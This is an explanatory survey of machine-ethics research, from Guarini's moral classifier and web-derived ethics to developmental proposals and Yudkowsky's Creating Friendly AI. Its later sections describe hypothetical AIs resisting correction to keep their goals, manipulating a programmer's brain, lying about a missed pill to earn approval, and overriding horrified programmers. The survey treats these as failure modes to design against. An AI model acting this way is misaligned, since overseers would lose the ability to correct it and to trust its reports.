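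Guarini also tested features separately. The network classified a case in which Jack kills Jill, with no motive or consequence, as impermissible, although the training set contained no such case. When he replaced the action with a meaningless input, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. He concluded that killing counted against an action and freedom counted in its favour, and that killing outweighed freedom when both were present.

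More surprisingly, the case of the difficult pregnancy was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network had classified it as impermissible. Guarini measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out each group is. Suppose, in one dimension, that the permissible cases centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible cases centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 7 is closer to 10 than to 0, but it is 1.75 standard deviations from the centre of the permissible group and 3 from the centre of the impermissible group, so by Mahalanobis distance it is closer to the permissible cases.

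Guarini's explanation is that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units, and the connections to the output unit then reverse the balance. He thought something similar might happen in people who condemn abortion after rape but feel the force of Thomson's comparison. A simpler explanation, at least for the network, is that the distance depends on all 24 dimensions while the verdict depends on a single weighted sum of them, so a case can resemble the permissible ones in most respects and still fall just on the impermissible side. The measure may also favour whichever group is more varied, as it does in the example above. Guarini accepted that another measure might give different results, but he thought his argument about contributions did not depend on the choice of measure.

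That argument is against holism, the view that what a feature contributes depends on its context. The most extreme holist treats killing to gain freedom as an indivisible whole, in which neither part contributes anything separately. Guarini replied that this leaves the arrangement of the cases unexplained, because adding killing reliably moves a case one way and adding freedom moves it the other. A less extreme holist accepts that each feature contributes separately but denies that it tends to count in any particular direction outside its context. Guarini objected that a learner would then have nothing to carry over to a new combination of features and would have to store every verdict separately.

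These objections mostly don't apply to Dancy's own position, which is more moderate. He accepts that killing may count against an action by default but thinks the context can cancel or reverse this. Guarini answered with an example about people trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the only exit. In one version they can escape only by killing him, in another they have to wound him gravely, and in a third they just ask him to make an effort. Even if all three actions are permissible, killing him seems morally much closer to wounding him than to asking him to move. This would be hard to explain if saving everybody's life had cancelled the reason against killing. The example is persuasive about killing, but it does not show that every other feature behaves the same way, and it does not depend on the neural network.

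The network's internal structure is better evidence about the labels than about morality. Guarini supplied the verdicts himself, and they seem to follow a pattern in which killing always counts against an action. If he had labelled the cases so that revenge counted against killing but in favour of letting someone die, a network with hidden units could have learned that reversal, and its hidden units would have given more support to holism. Still, his result damages Dancy's suggestion, because a network without any written rules behaved as if it had contributory standards. Dancy could reply that a regularity in someone's judgments need not be a principle that guides them.

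Guarini thought a position between the two camps might be correct. On this view, people could learn morality only if features had strong tendencies to count in one direction, but the exceptions would be too numerous for anyone to list in words. He said he had not shown this, and that there was no reason to believe it was true of his network in its current form.

### What the network lacks

The classifier cannot output reasons for its verdicts, so it could not take part in the kind of argument Guarini considered essential. He suggested that a second system might analyze the hidden units and make the implicit standards explicit, but he did not build it. Such a system could misstate the standards, as people do when they try to explain their own intuitions.

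The network can also use only the features that its case descriptions mention. Rape and slavery are alike because both violate a person's autonomy, but their descriptions need not share any phrases. To teach the network about autonomy, Guarini would have to redescribe the relevant cases and retrain it, whereas a person who learns the concept may see the similarity at once.

With 57 units and 18 phrases, the classifier is a toy model, as Guarini acknowledged. He defended simple models as clear enough for people to criticise in detail, which is a fair defence for a philosophical experiment. As a way to build ethical machines, however, the method was still at a very early stage. In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Don Howard and Ioan Muntean credited Guarini, among others, with the idea that moral agents should learn patterns from data instead of following rules, and proposed combining neural networks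 with simulated evolution. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) objects that Howard and Muntean omitted crucial details and published only fragmentary results, which left it unclear how such an agent would do anything beyond classifying cases.

### Moral common sense from the web

In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (2005), Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, computer scientists at Hokkaido University in Japan, proposed a different answer to the shortage of moral examples, which was to take moral common sense from the web by counting words. They thought most people behave ethically without studying ethics, just as they speak correctly without studying grammar, and asked whether it might be safer to have machines "imitating millions not few".

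Their program searches Japanese web pages for a phrase and counts the emotional words near it. The simplest version of its score is:

positiveness = (liked + 1.3 × loved) / (disliked + 1.3 × hated)

The 2005 paper prints the labels the other way round, but this must be a mistake, since a low score is bad in its text. If "cold beer" appears near "liked" 800 times, "loved" 200 times, "disliked" 100 times and "hated" 50 times, it scores 1,060/165, or about 6.4. If the counts for "warm beer" are 50, 10, 200 and 100, it scores 63/330, or about 0.2, so a household robot would avoid serving it.

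The program also looks for typical sequences of events, so the same action can count differently in different settings. Escaping is usually neutral, for example, but negative as part of a robbery. A particularist might welcome this, although the program still gets its answer by counting. Rzepka and Araki planned to test the method in a simulated flat, where a robot would have to deal with fires and intruders while its owner was out. They expected the robot to call the emergency services when it met an intruder, because that is what people usually do.

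Nine years later, Rzepka and Araki (2014), in *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, reported that their system's judgments were accurate in 77.8 per cent of cases. The system dealt only with short phrases such as "to poison a dog", and most of its failures came from missing context. As a safeguard, it adopted a judgment only when more than two-thirds of the opinions it found agreed, and otherwise avoided the action. This resembles the Andersons' rule about consensus, except that the opinions came from web users rather than ethicists.

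Using the web removes the dependence on one researcher's labels, but people do not write about an action in proportion to how wrong it is. Rzepka and Araki acknowledged that bloggers may not represent society and that the majority may be mistaken, and they planned to check popular beliefs against sources such as highly cited research papers. Such checks might correct a false belief about medicine but would help less with a popular prejudice. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues later trained Delphi directly on moral judgments (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021), so they did not have to infer those judgments from the surrounding words.

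### Moral concepts inside language models

Researchers can now ask Guarini's question about networks trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text. Much of this work uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these categories correspond to highly separable directions in the models' internal states. A model can therefore distinguish loyalty from harm without the kind of labelled cases that Guarini gave his network.

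*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compared the directions that six linear probes found in a model's internal states. Each probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one moral category. The six directions shared a common moral component but remained distinct, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 0 means that two directions are unrelated and 1 that they are identical.

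For dilemmas in which two categories conflict, such as loyalty to a friend and fairness to a stranger, the direction for the dilemma partly combined the directions for the two categories, with a match 2.7 times as strong as for mismatched pairs. But most of its variance was specific to the conflict between the two categories.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that each moral feature contributes a fixed amount, because a dilemma should then be little more than the sum of its parts. It fits both Guarini's weak contributory standards, which let one feature strengthen or weaken another, and Dancy's moderate holism. The probes detect whether loyalty is at issue in a text, but Guarini and Dancy disagree about whether a feature such as loyalty always counts the same way. A more direct test would be to strengthen the loyalty direction inside a model while it judges many different cases. If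 the model then judged some disloyal acts more harshly and others less harshly, it would be treating loyalty as Dancy says people should.

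## Proposals for machines that would develop morally as children do

Guarini gave his network a verdict for every training case, but children get few lessons of that kind. Most learn to behave decently over some years by acting and seeing how other people react. Several researchers hoped a machine could learn in the same way. Most of what they published was design rather than software.

### Turing's child machine

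The idea goes back to Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). Turing suggested that researchers write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing one that imitates an adult's. He hoped that a child's mind had so little built-in mechanism that the first program would be fairly easy to write. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

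The teacher would use rewards and punishments, making the machine more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward and less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment. Turing also wanted the teacher to give instructions in a symbolic language, because the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information reaches the pupil. MedEthEx's dilemma, for example, has 18 possible cases with two possible answers each. A machine with no prior preference among the 2¹⁸ ways to answer them all would need a reward or punishment in every case.

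Turing had taught a child machine of his own a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He was aiming for intelligence in general and did not propose moral lessons. He also remarked that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine, which is more worrying when the machine is learning right from wrong.

### Learning, evolution and habit

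Half a century later, Allen, Varner and Zinser considered moral development as a way to produce an artificial moral agent. Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial Morality*, described the field's main goal as designing machines that act as if they were moral agents, and discussed how the criteria of success depend on the strategy. Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, defined "bottom-up" more precisely, saying that a bottom-up designer may use an ethical theory to specify the task but not how the machine works inside. For example, a designer could use utilitarian standards to judge whether a care robot has behaved well, but leave the robot to discover how to behave well.

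Machines that learn come closest to developing as children do. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach describes a robot that tries various courses of action and learns from the rewards it receives for praiseworthy ones. He expected psychologists' theories of moral development to inspire such designs eventually, but in 2009 he thought learning algorithms were far from matching even very young children.

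Evolution works on a population instead of a single pupil. Among the works that Allen and colleagues cite is Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton's "The Evolution of Cooperation" (1981), which studied a simple game. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. A reciprocator cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move, while a cheat never cooperates. Over ten rounds the scores are as follows:

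| | Against a reciprocator | Against a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator scores | 30 | 9 |
| Cheat scores | 14 | 10 |

If agents meet at random and leave offspring in proportion to their scores, reciprocators spread once they make up more than one in 17 of the population. Nobody has to program cooperation into the whole population. But the simulation selects for high scores, and a reciprocator has no reason to help anyone who can't return the favour, which would include most of a care robot's patients.

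The third model was training good habits. Aristotle thought that people become brave by doing brave things, and a neural network also changes gradually with practice. *Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009), a chapter of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*, treats virtues as a hybrid of the two approaches. A designer can describe honesty in advance, but the machine would acquire it through experience. A trainer still has to recognise honest acts to reward them, so the trainer's verdicts matter here as much as the ethicists' did in MedEthEx.

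Dancy, the particularist, thought machines might have an advantage over children. In an online discussion of Allen's essay *The Future of Moral Machines*, he suggested that neural networks might learn from earlier cases under guidance, much as children do, and that engineers might then copy the resulting changes into other machines. People cannot pass on practical judgment this way, so each person has to learn it afresh. Copying would save a lot of teaching, but it would also spread a bad teacher's mistakes.

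### Lang's search for better ethics

Christopher Lang, at the University of Wisconsin, relied most on the machine's own learning. In a 2002 paper he proposed "quest ethics", in which a machine keeps searching for better ways to reach a goal such as being just, and never settles on fixed rules. One way to search is hill climbing, where the machine repeatedly makes a small change to its behaviour and keeps the change if the result scores better.

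Hill climbing can stop too early. Suppose patients rate a robot's reminders out of ten. Reminding a man twice a day scores 6, and reminding him once or three times scores 5, so the robot stays with two. Asking him when he wants his reminders and keeping to those times would score 9. But this takes two changes, and making only the first, so that the robot asks him but ignores his answer, scores 2. The robot tries it, sees the score fall and goes back to two reminders a day. A search that sometimes accepts a worse result can get past this point, but then the robot has to treat some patients worse to learn.

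Trial and error is also slow where errors are rare and serious. Suppose designers want to show that a robot does serious harm in fewer than one decision in a thousand. They would need about 3,000 harmless decisions in a row to be 95 per cent confident, because a robot that does harm at exactly that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 decisions without any (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At ten decisions a day, that takes 300 days, and the count starts again whenever the robot's behaviour changes. Simulated patients would make this faster and safer, but they behave only as their programmers expect.

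The search is also not guaranteed to end somewhere good. Lang addressed this worry when he announced a revised version of the paper in *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences*. Readers' comments had persuaded him that we have no more reason to expect learning machines to turn out badly than to expect our children to. He added that the paper might explain why he encouraged his own children to work ethics out for themselves.

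The comparison with raising children is less reassuring than Lang thought. Parents can be fairly optimistic because people have raised billions of children and know roughly how they turn out, while nobody has that experience with learning machines. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel also compared teaching a machine to teaching a child, but warned that failure with a machine could have much graver consequences.

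### Goertzel and Bugaj's stages

Ben Goertzel was working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as broad a range of tasks as a person can. In 2002 Goertzel had proposed giving an AI its values through a combination of explicit programming and teaching by experience. He and Stephan Bugaj then presented a theory of ethical stages at a workshop held after AGI-08, the first conference on AGI. It combines Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of how reasoning about justice matures with Carol Gilligan's, which is about empathy and relationships. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, set out the four stages in detail:

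| Stage | Moral reasoning | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | No consistent regard for the rights, intentions or feelings of others | Present but erratic |
| Conventional | Grasps the Golden Rule, fairness, and law and order | More consistent, especially towards those like itself |
| Mature | Works its principles into a coherent system and tests them against experience | Reason extends it to unfamiliar people and decides when to act on it |
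| Enlightened | Gives up moral certainty, judges case by case and may revise its deepest beliefs | Extends to all sentient beings |

A mind has to integrate logic with empathy to get past the conventional stage. Goertzel (2009), in *AGI, Ethics, Cognitive Synergy and Ethical Synergy*, extended this idea to five kinds of ethical knowledge, each tied to a kind of memory. For example, episodic memory lets a machine compare a situation with earlier ones, and procedural memory holds habits of doing right that the machine may not be able to explain.

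The teacher has to fit the lessons to the machine's stage of development. Goertzel and Pitt thought it pointless to lecture an AGI on the nature of justice before it had learned to share with its peers. The teacher should reward or reproach it for its decisions in real situations, explain why, and visibly follow the same principles. The teacher's example matters because the machine would learn largely by imitation. Bugaj and Goertzel feared it could learn hypocrisy by watching people break the rules they taught. They also thought nobody should expect an AGI to follow a principle until it had seen many examples of it in action.

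A pupil also needs some reason to act on its teacher's judgments. Goertzel and Pitt proposed starting their own system, OpenCog, with a bias towards seeking its teacher's approval. The teacher could then guide the system by giving or withholding approval, but could respond only to what they noticed. A care robot that lied about a missed pill without being caught would earn the same approval as one whose patient had taken it.

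The systems researchers had built were much simpler. The proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* describe a method for teaching artificial animals in the virtual world Second Life. To teach a dog to fetch, for example, a teacher first demonstrates fetching. The program generates candidate procedures, uses the demonstrations to estimate how good each one is, and tries the promising ones. The teacher rewards good attempts and can correct the dog during an attempt. Like the ethical proposals, this method combines imitation, reward and correction, but the animals were learning behaviours, not ethics.

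By 2012, OpenCog's virtual characters acted on demands such as energy, certainty and company. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they had not chosen these demands to promote friendliness, and that they intended to have human players teach the characters ethics but had not yet done so. The theory of stages therefore remained untested. It describes what a mind can do at each stage, but there was no AGI on which to test whether teaching would move a machine from one stage to the next.

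### Bodies, emotions and goals

Human children start with capacities that their upbringing builds on. Goertzel and Pitt traced the roots of empathy to bodily experience, such as an infant's physical contact with its parents and people's ability to breathe in time with one another. A game character or a metal robot lacks this experience, so an upbringing that works for a child may not work for the machine.

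Goertzel and Pitt's answer was to give an AGI a few stable top-level goals and let it derive the rest, unlike people, who pick up goals, drop them and pursue several that conflict. This is hard to reconcile with their enlightened stage, in which a mind is open to changing even its deepest ethical beliefs. They suggested that one of the top goals should be to understand the others better, so that the machine could learn more about what its goals mean without abandoning them. But the moral content of a goal as broad as helping people depends mostly on how the machine interprets it, and that interpretation could still change a great deal.

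They admitted that nothing could guarantee a good outcome and that they were only trying to improve the odds. The problem is especially serious for a machine that surpasses its teachers, as Yudkowsky expected of the seed AI he planned to teach.

Wallach thought that moral machines would need abilities besides reasoning, such as reading facial expressions and understanding that others have beliefs and desires different from their own. Some theorists object that a machine without consciousness or real moral feelings can't be a moral agent. Wallach replied that even if they are right, people will need robots that take moral considerations into account, because otherwise the robots may hurt someone. He also thought that lacking some human emotions might help machines act morally, since fear and prejudice often stop people from doing what is right.

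Researchers could give a machine some of a child's abilities without making it develop as a child does. *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* describes Eddie, a four-year-old character in Second Life who reasons about his own beliefs as children of that age do. His designers wrote a formal theory of how minds represent beliefs instead of waiting for him to develop one.

### LIDA

Wallach and colleagues accepted that the technology of the time limited what bottom-up development could achieve. They expected that hybrid systems, which learn flexible responses and also check them against explicit principles, would eventually be necessary. The most detailed architecture they offered was LIDA, a model of human cognition by the computer scientist Stan Franklin.

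LIDA builds on global workspace theory, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars proposed as an account of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and form coalitions that compete for attention. The winning coalition broadcasts its contents to all the others, which can then help decide what to do. LIDA repeats such a cycle five to ten times a second. In each cycle the agent interprets what it perceives, one coalition wins, and the agent selects an action. It also learns from every broadcast.

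A single cycle is enough for a quick reaction, such as catching a patient who stumbles. Wallach and colleagues considered many such reactions ethical because habits and feelings also express values. Success reinforces a response, while failure inhibits it and may prompt the agent to re-examine how it chose.

Harder decisions take many cycles. For these, LIDA uses an idea from the psychologist William James, in which one process proposes an action and others may object to or support it. If no objection arrives before a timer runs out, the agent adopts the proposal. Suppose a woman refuses her pill. One process in a care robot proposes telling her daughter. Another objects, because the woman has asked for privacy and the robot has a rule about keeping confidences. A third proposes asking her why she refused. No process objects, so the robot asks her. If this takes two seconds, it spans 10 to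 20 cycles.

The design allows for both learned feelings and explicit rules, and it suits an agent that has to act before it has thought of everything. But it treats the lack of an objection as approval. If the robot has never learned that the woman is afraid of her daughter, or recalls it too late, there is one fewer objection to telling the daughter. How well the robot decides depends on which objections it has learned to raise from experience, and the architecture cannot supply those by itself.

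Franklin's group had earlier built IDA, a program that negotiated with US Navy sailors by email about their next postings. LIDA added several kinds of learning to IDA's design, but its moral decision-making was only a proposal. Wallach and colleagues said that no computer system could yet make sophisticated moral decisions, and called the existing programs by McLaren, Guarini and the Andersons rudimentary.

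### Artificial virtuous agents

The philosopher Jakob Stenseke later built agents that learn something like virtues. In his thesis, *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues that engineers should develop moral machines from the bottom up, paying close attention to the human practices the machines will join. The thesis includes a simulation of a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals who each pursue their own interest leave everyone worse off.

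The agents in the simulation live on an island without food and have to cross bridges to other islands to find some. An agent may fall into the water on the way, and it survives only if another agent risks rescuing it. Each virtue is a disposition to act in a certain way. A more courageous agent, for example, is more likely to attempt a rescue. The agents adjust these dispositions based on experience, and they learned to deal with problems of cooperation.

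This simulation goes well beyond the earlier proposals, because its agents act, experience the results and change in response. It is also a hybrid, because the agents learn their dispositions from the bottom up, but the designer decides from the top down what counts as flourishing, and so which results the agents learn to seek. Agents that valued only their own survival could learn quite different characters in the same world. The simulation also defines in advance which acts are brave, whereas a care robot would have to distinguish courage from recklessness itself.

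### The moral Turing test

Designers of a machine that develops morally need a way to tell when it has learned enough. Allen, Varner and Zinser first considered having a judge question a machine and a person about morality, but saw that this would favour agents who are good at explaining themselves, although people can behave well without being able to say why. They therefore proposed a version without conversation, in which the judge compares descriptions of actions.

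Under that version, a machine could fail because it behaved better than people do, which would let the judge identify it. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore considered asking the judge which of the two had acted less morally. The machine would pass if the judge did not choose it more often than the person. This removes the penalty for behaving well, but a machine that acted better than the person in 95 pairs out of 100 and monstrously in the other five would still pass easily.

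The problem of the machine that is too good has since come up in practice. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to compare people's moral evaluations with those of the language model GPT-4. The participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure. When then asked to identify the computer's evaluations, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's were better.

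Beavers (2011) objects more fundamentally that the test makes conscience and the rest of a moral agent's inner life optional. He sees the same fault in the move towards virtues and hybrid designs, because it also puts behaviour first. He argues that if morality is only a procedure that produces the right output, nothing remains of the inner sanctions that hold people to it, and the result is a kind of nihilism. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*. Behaviour may well matter most to someone choosing a care robot, but Beavers's point also matters in practice. A person with a conscience has a reason to behave well when nobody is checking, and a judge who reads a sample of a machine's actions cannot tell whether it has anything that serves the same purpose as a conscience.

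The test also fits poorly with a machine that keeps learning, because a pass applies only to the machine as it was when it performed the actions the judge compared. Lang's machine would never stop revising its ethics, so it would have to retake the test repeatedly, and each result would be out of date as soon as the machine changed.

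## How Creating Friendly AI planned to teach by example

The seed AI that Yudkowsky hoped to teach would keep rewriting itself, so a lesson would last only if the AI wanted to keep it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky divided the work into problems of content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting a particular moral decision right. Acquisition means building an AI that can learn to get such decisions right, and structure means building one that wants to learn. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure. But he also thought that anyone able to build an AI intelligent enough to need good morals would already have solved the general problem of learning, so only structure was specific to Friendly AI.

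Once the structure was in place, he expected programmers to teach moral content in essentially the same way as any other skill. They would find situations that differ in whether a concept applies and label them so that the AI could learn the concept's boundary. He called these contrasts "trainable differences". His account of the teaching takes up only about two pages of a very long book, and most of it describes a short series of these contrasts, each separating two things the AI might otherwise confuse.

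### Why structure came before content

Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, and he illustrated the danger with four versions of a comic scene. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI takes this to mean turning the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first version, it refuses to be corrected because changing its goal would lead to fewer copies. In the second, its highest goal is the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, so it decides to rewire his brain to make him satisfied. In the third, it accepts the correction but has already transformed the Midwest. In the fourth, it suspects that it may have misunderstood, works out that checking would take only a few seconds, and asks him.

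The instruction is equally bad in all four versions, so how much harm it does depends only on the AI's attitude to its own goals. This was Yudkowsky's main reason for caring more about structure than moral content. His other reason was that a design can be finished, but there is always more moral content to add. Similarly, human genes contain a limited amount of information about how to build the part of the brain that stores memories, and that part can then store a lifetime of them.

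Yudkowsky even thought that, given a good enough structure, the teachers might not need a theory of ethics. They could answer the AI's questions about real and hypothetical decisions, explain their reasons when it asked, and leave it to generalise. Someone working on gut instinct might then produce the same AI as an expert would. He stressed the word "might", because the AI would still need some strong initial ideas about what to absorb and what to ignore. Those ideas are moral content too, so even with the structure, the programmers would have to get some moral content right at the start, though less than they would without it.

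### Labels as evidence

An AI with fixed goals has a reason to resist its teachers. Suppose it has three goals and a programmer wants to delete one. Judged by its current goals, the AI does better to stop her, because its future self will then pursue all three goals instead of two.

The AI has no reason to protect its beliefs about how to reach a goal. If it carries out users' requests only because it expects this to benefit people, it loses nothing by stopping when it learns that a request would do harm. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its highest goals the same way, as guesses that could be wrong. He called this design external reference semantics, because the guesses refer to something outside the AI. Changing the guesses doesn't change what they refer to, just as the sky stays blue if the AI comes to believe it is green.

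*Creating Friendly AI* proposed that the AI treat any description of Friendliness, such as fulfilling people's requests without overriding their will, as an approximation, and aim at what it approximates. Tampering with the description would then achieve nothing, and a programmer's correction would be useful information. If the AI instead aimed to satisfy whatever it had stored under the name "Friendliness", it could succeed by storing something easier. If it aimed to satisfy one particular description, it couldn't do this, but it would resist improvements to that description.

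In the simplest lesson, the programmer labels the AI's actions, typing "You have been Friendly" after some and "You have not been Friendly" or "You have been unFriendly" after others. The AI believes that she knows something about Friendliness and that this knowledge causes what she types, so it treats each label as evidence.

Yudkowsky worked through an example with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The AI considers 100,000 ways the world might be, and in 90,000 of them some action X is Friendly. It also has expectations about what the programmer would say in each case:

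| Programmer's statement | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Probability that X is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

If she says that X is unFriendly, only 9,009 of the worlds remain possible, and X is Friendly in 9 of them. Her one statement therefore reverses the AI's belief, held with 90 per cent confidence, that X is Friendly.

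Nearly all of that force comes from the assumption that she would wrongly condemn a Friendly action only once in 10,000 times. If she did so once in 100 times, 900 worlds would remain in which X was Friendly, and the AI would still give X a 9 per cent chance of being Friendly after she condemned it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made such numbers up. A young AI would also have to take them from its programmers, who would in effect be vouching for their own reliability.

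He thought this circle was harmless as long as the programmers told the truth, since the AI could test their reliability on other matters. But the circle gave them a strong reason to be honest. If a nervous programmer says she is 99 per cent sure of things that turn out to be wrong one time in five, the AI will learn to treat "99 per cent" as 80 per cent. A deliberate lie could do much more damage, because a programmer who lies about one thing may also have lied about how to detect lies.

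Labels can also teach exceptions. Suppose the AI is 98 per cent confident that fulfilling a user's request is Friendly. A user presses a button to show that he is happy, but the programmers type that the AI has been unFriendly. After several such cases, the AI looks for a description that fits the failures but not the successes. In Yudkowsky's example, it might learn that requests from Saddam Hussein tend to lead to unFriendly results.

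To generalise like this, the AI has to expect some order in the target. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic controller whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to get each vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour. After four thousand such statements, it will probably guess 40 for the next vehicle, especially if it realises that the programmers have a general rule in mind. But if it treats the target as whatever they type, it has nothing to guess about until they type it.

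### From keystrokes to intentions

The AI cannot learn from the labels alone whether it should care about the programmer's words or about what she means by them. Yudkowsky proposed to teach this with a spelling mistake. The programmer types "You have been Fierndly", then corrects it to "Friendly" and explains that she hit the wrong keys. The AI should conclude that she intended one sentence, that something interfered before it reached the screen, and that she noticed the difference and fixed it. He acknowledged that an AI able to follow her explanation would have guessed what she meant long before. The correction is useful because it gives the AI a case where the words and the intention differ.

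The next contrast is between what the programmer thinks and what is true. Yudkowsky wanted to begin with factual errors, where the programmer bases a decision on a belief that later evidence refutes. For example, a programmer might label a care robot unFriendly for waking a patient to take a pill, because she believes the pill is a vitamin. The next day she learns that it is a heart drug and withdraws the label. She typed exactly what she meant on both days, so the AI cannot use the spelling lesson to explain the change and has to think of her as someone whose beliefs can be wrong.

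At first the AI would simply follow a rule that a programmer's later statements usually replace her earlier ones. Once it understood that people learn things and change their minds, it would have a reason for the rule and could see when the rule might fail, for example when the programmer had corrected herself because of a false report.

### Shapers

Even after the programmer's factual errors are corrected, the AI might still draw the dangerous conclusion that an action is right because a well-informed programmer approves of it. It might then try to change what she approves of, like the AI that planned to rewire its programmer's brain. It has to learn that her moral judgments are good when she reaches them in a good way, not simply because she holds them.

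To create this contrast, Yudkowsky suggested a philosophical conversation in which the AI works out how the programmer thinks and checks its conclusions with her. The AI would look for what he called shapers, the beliefs and tendencies that produce a person's moral goals or modify other shapers.

Suppose somebody proposes that requests from people whose surnames begin with P should count for half as much as other people's. Most of us would reject this at once, and if asked why, we might say that everyone deserves equal consideration. Equality is a shaper, and Yudkowsky thought it came from a more basic one, a tendency to demand that any exceptional treatment be justified by some exceptional fact about the person. An AI that had learned these shapers, and not only the verdict about P, could reject the same proposal about Q.

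Shapers would also let the AI correct a verdict that nobody had withdrawn. Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky describes an imaginary planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want to prevent accidents but disagree about which side is safer. Suppose a programmer there says that making everyone drive on the left is the moral choice. The AI traces her verdict to a wish to save lives and a false belief that the left is safer. It keeps the wish, corrects the belief and concludes that everyone should drive on the right.

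Sometimes a programmer will feel sure that an action is wrong without being able to say exactly why. Yudkowsky wanted her to be able to mark such a verdict as an "anchor". If her argument for it later proved wrong, the AI would take the verdict as a sign that she might have had another good reason, and look for that reason rather than simply drop the verdict.

Yudkowsky expected this method to make the choice of teacher matter less. When people are asked again and again to justify themselves, they tend to appeal to ideas that are more and more widely shared, so two AIs that learned their teachers' justifications should be closer in outlook than the teachers are. The AI would eventually rely on what nearly all humans have in common. He thought selfishness would mostly cancel out, since each person favours someone different, while altruism would add up.

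This may well work for selfishness, but combining people's outlooks would preserve a bias that everyone shares. If nearly everyone cared too little about animals, for instance, the AI could find the fault only if some other part of human morality, such as the demand for a reason behind unequal treatment, counted against it strongly enough.

### Asking before acting

Yudkowsky suggests several safeguards for the teaching. If the AI guesses that the programmer has made a typing error, it should wait for her to correct it before acting on the guess. If a short new statement would overturn much of her earlier teaching, the AI should question her before going on. It should also treat its conclusions about her deeper shapers as tentative and give more weight to the moral judgments that she and it are surest of.

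Yudkowsky wanted the AI to ask its programmers because it was uncertain about its goals, not because of a separate rule that it might one day find a reason to discard. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. Yudkowsky multiplied these to get an 81 per cent chance that the plan is Friendly. If the AI cut itself off from its programmers, it would lose its best means of finding out what was wrong with the description. In another of his examples, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the right goal if it asks the programmers and a 50 per cent chance if it does not.

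Asking usually does little harm. Suppose a delay does one unit of harm and acting on a misunderstanding does a million. The AI should then ask whenever it thinks the chance of a misunderstanding is above one in a million. This protects people well as long as the AI's estimate is reasonable. But whatever led it to misunderstand its instructions may also have made it too confident to ask.

### The conversation with Aileen

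A year after the book appeared, Yudkowsky (2002) gave an example that he thought the book should have included, in *Re*, a reply to a question on a mailing list. In the example, a programmer talks to an imaginary AI called Aileen about the scenes with the mommy and daddy instruction. The programmer points out that the AI's plans horrify its maker every time, and that the AI cannot see what it is missing. Such horror is therefore a sign that somebody made a mistake in building the AI.

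Programmers' horror does not always mean that their AI is wrong. Selfish programmers might be horrified that their AI had become wiser than they were and would not make them kings of the world. When Aileen asks how this case differs from the comic scenes, the programmer replies that the selfish programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent, while those in the comic scenes would still think that their AI was wrong. Until Aileen is well beyond human intelligence, it should assume that horrified programmers are right, even when this seems impossible.

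Aileen then reports that it can store this advice, but that in a real case it would conclude from its basic reasoning that the programmers were mistaken, and would act on that conclusion. The programmer first suggests that Aileen treat every statement as possibly false. This barely helps, because general doubt gives Aileen no particular reason to side with the programmers. The programmer then points out that if Aileen defers to programmers who are wrong, it will probably still be able to notice and correct the mistake later, whereas defying programmers who are right may do permanent damage.

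Aileen accepts this and also concludes that if the programmers ever contradict what they taught it about recognising mistakes just to get it to agree with them, they are more likely to be the ones in the wrong.

The conversation combines most of the methods in the book. The programmer uses examples of failure, Aileen asks where the boundary lies, and both look for the reason behind the verdict. It also shows an advantage of teaching a pupil that can talk, since the programmer learns from Aileen, before anything goes wrong, that the lesson has not worked. But Yudkowsky wrote both parts, so Aileen raises only difficulties he had thought of and accepts an answer when he finds it convincing.

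Yudkowsky warned readers not to take his example conversation between a programmer and an AI literally. A programmer who actually had it would be in "a hell of a lot of trouble", because an AI that understood so much should have had these lessons much earlier. He also suggested putting a copy of the AI on secure hardware, testing it until it failed, and then teaching the AI whatever would have let it recognise and avoid that failure.

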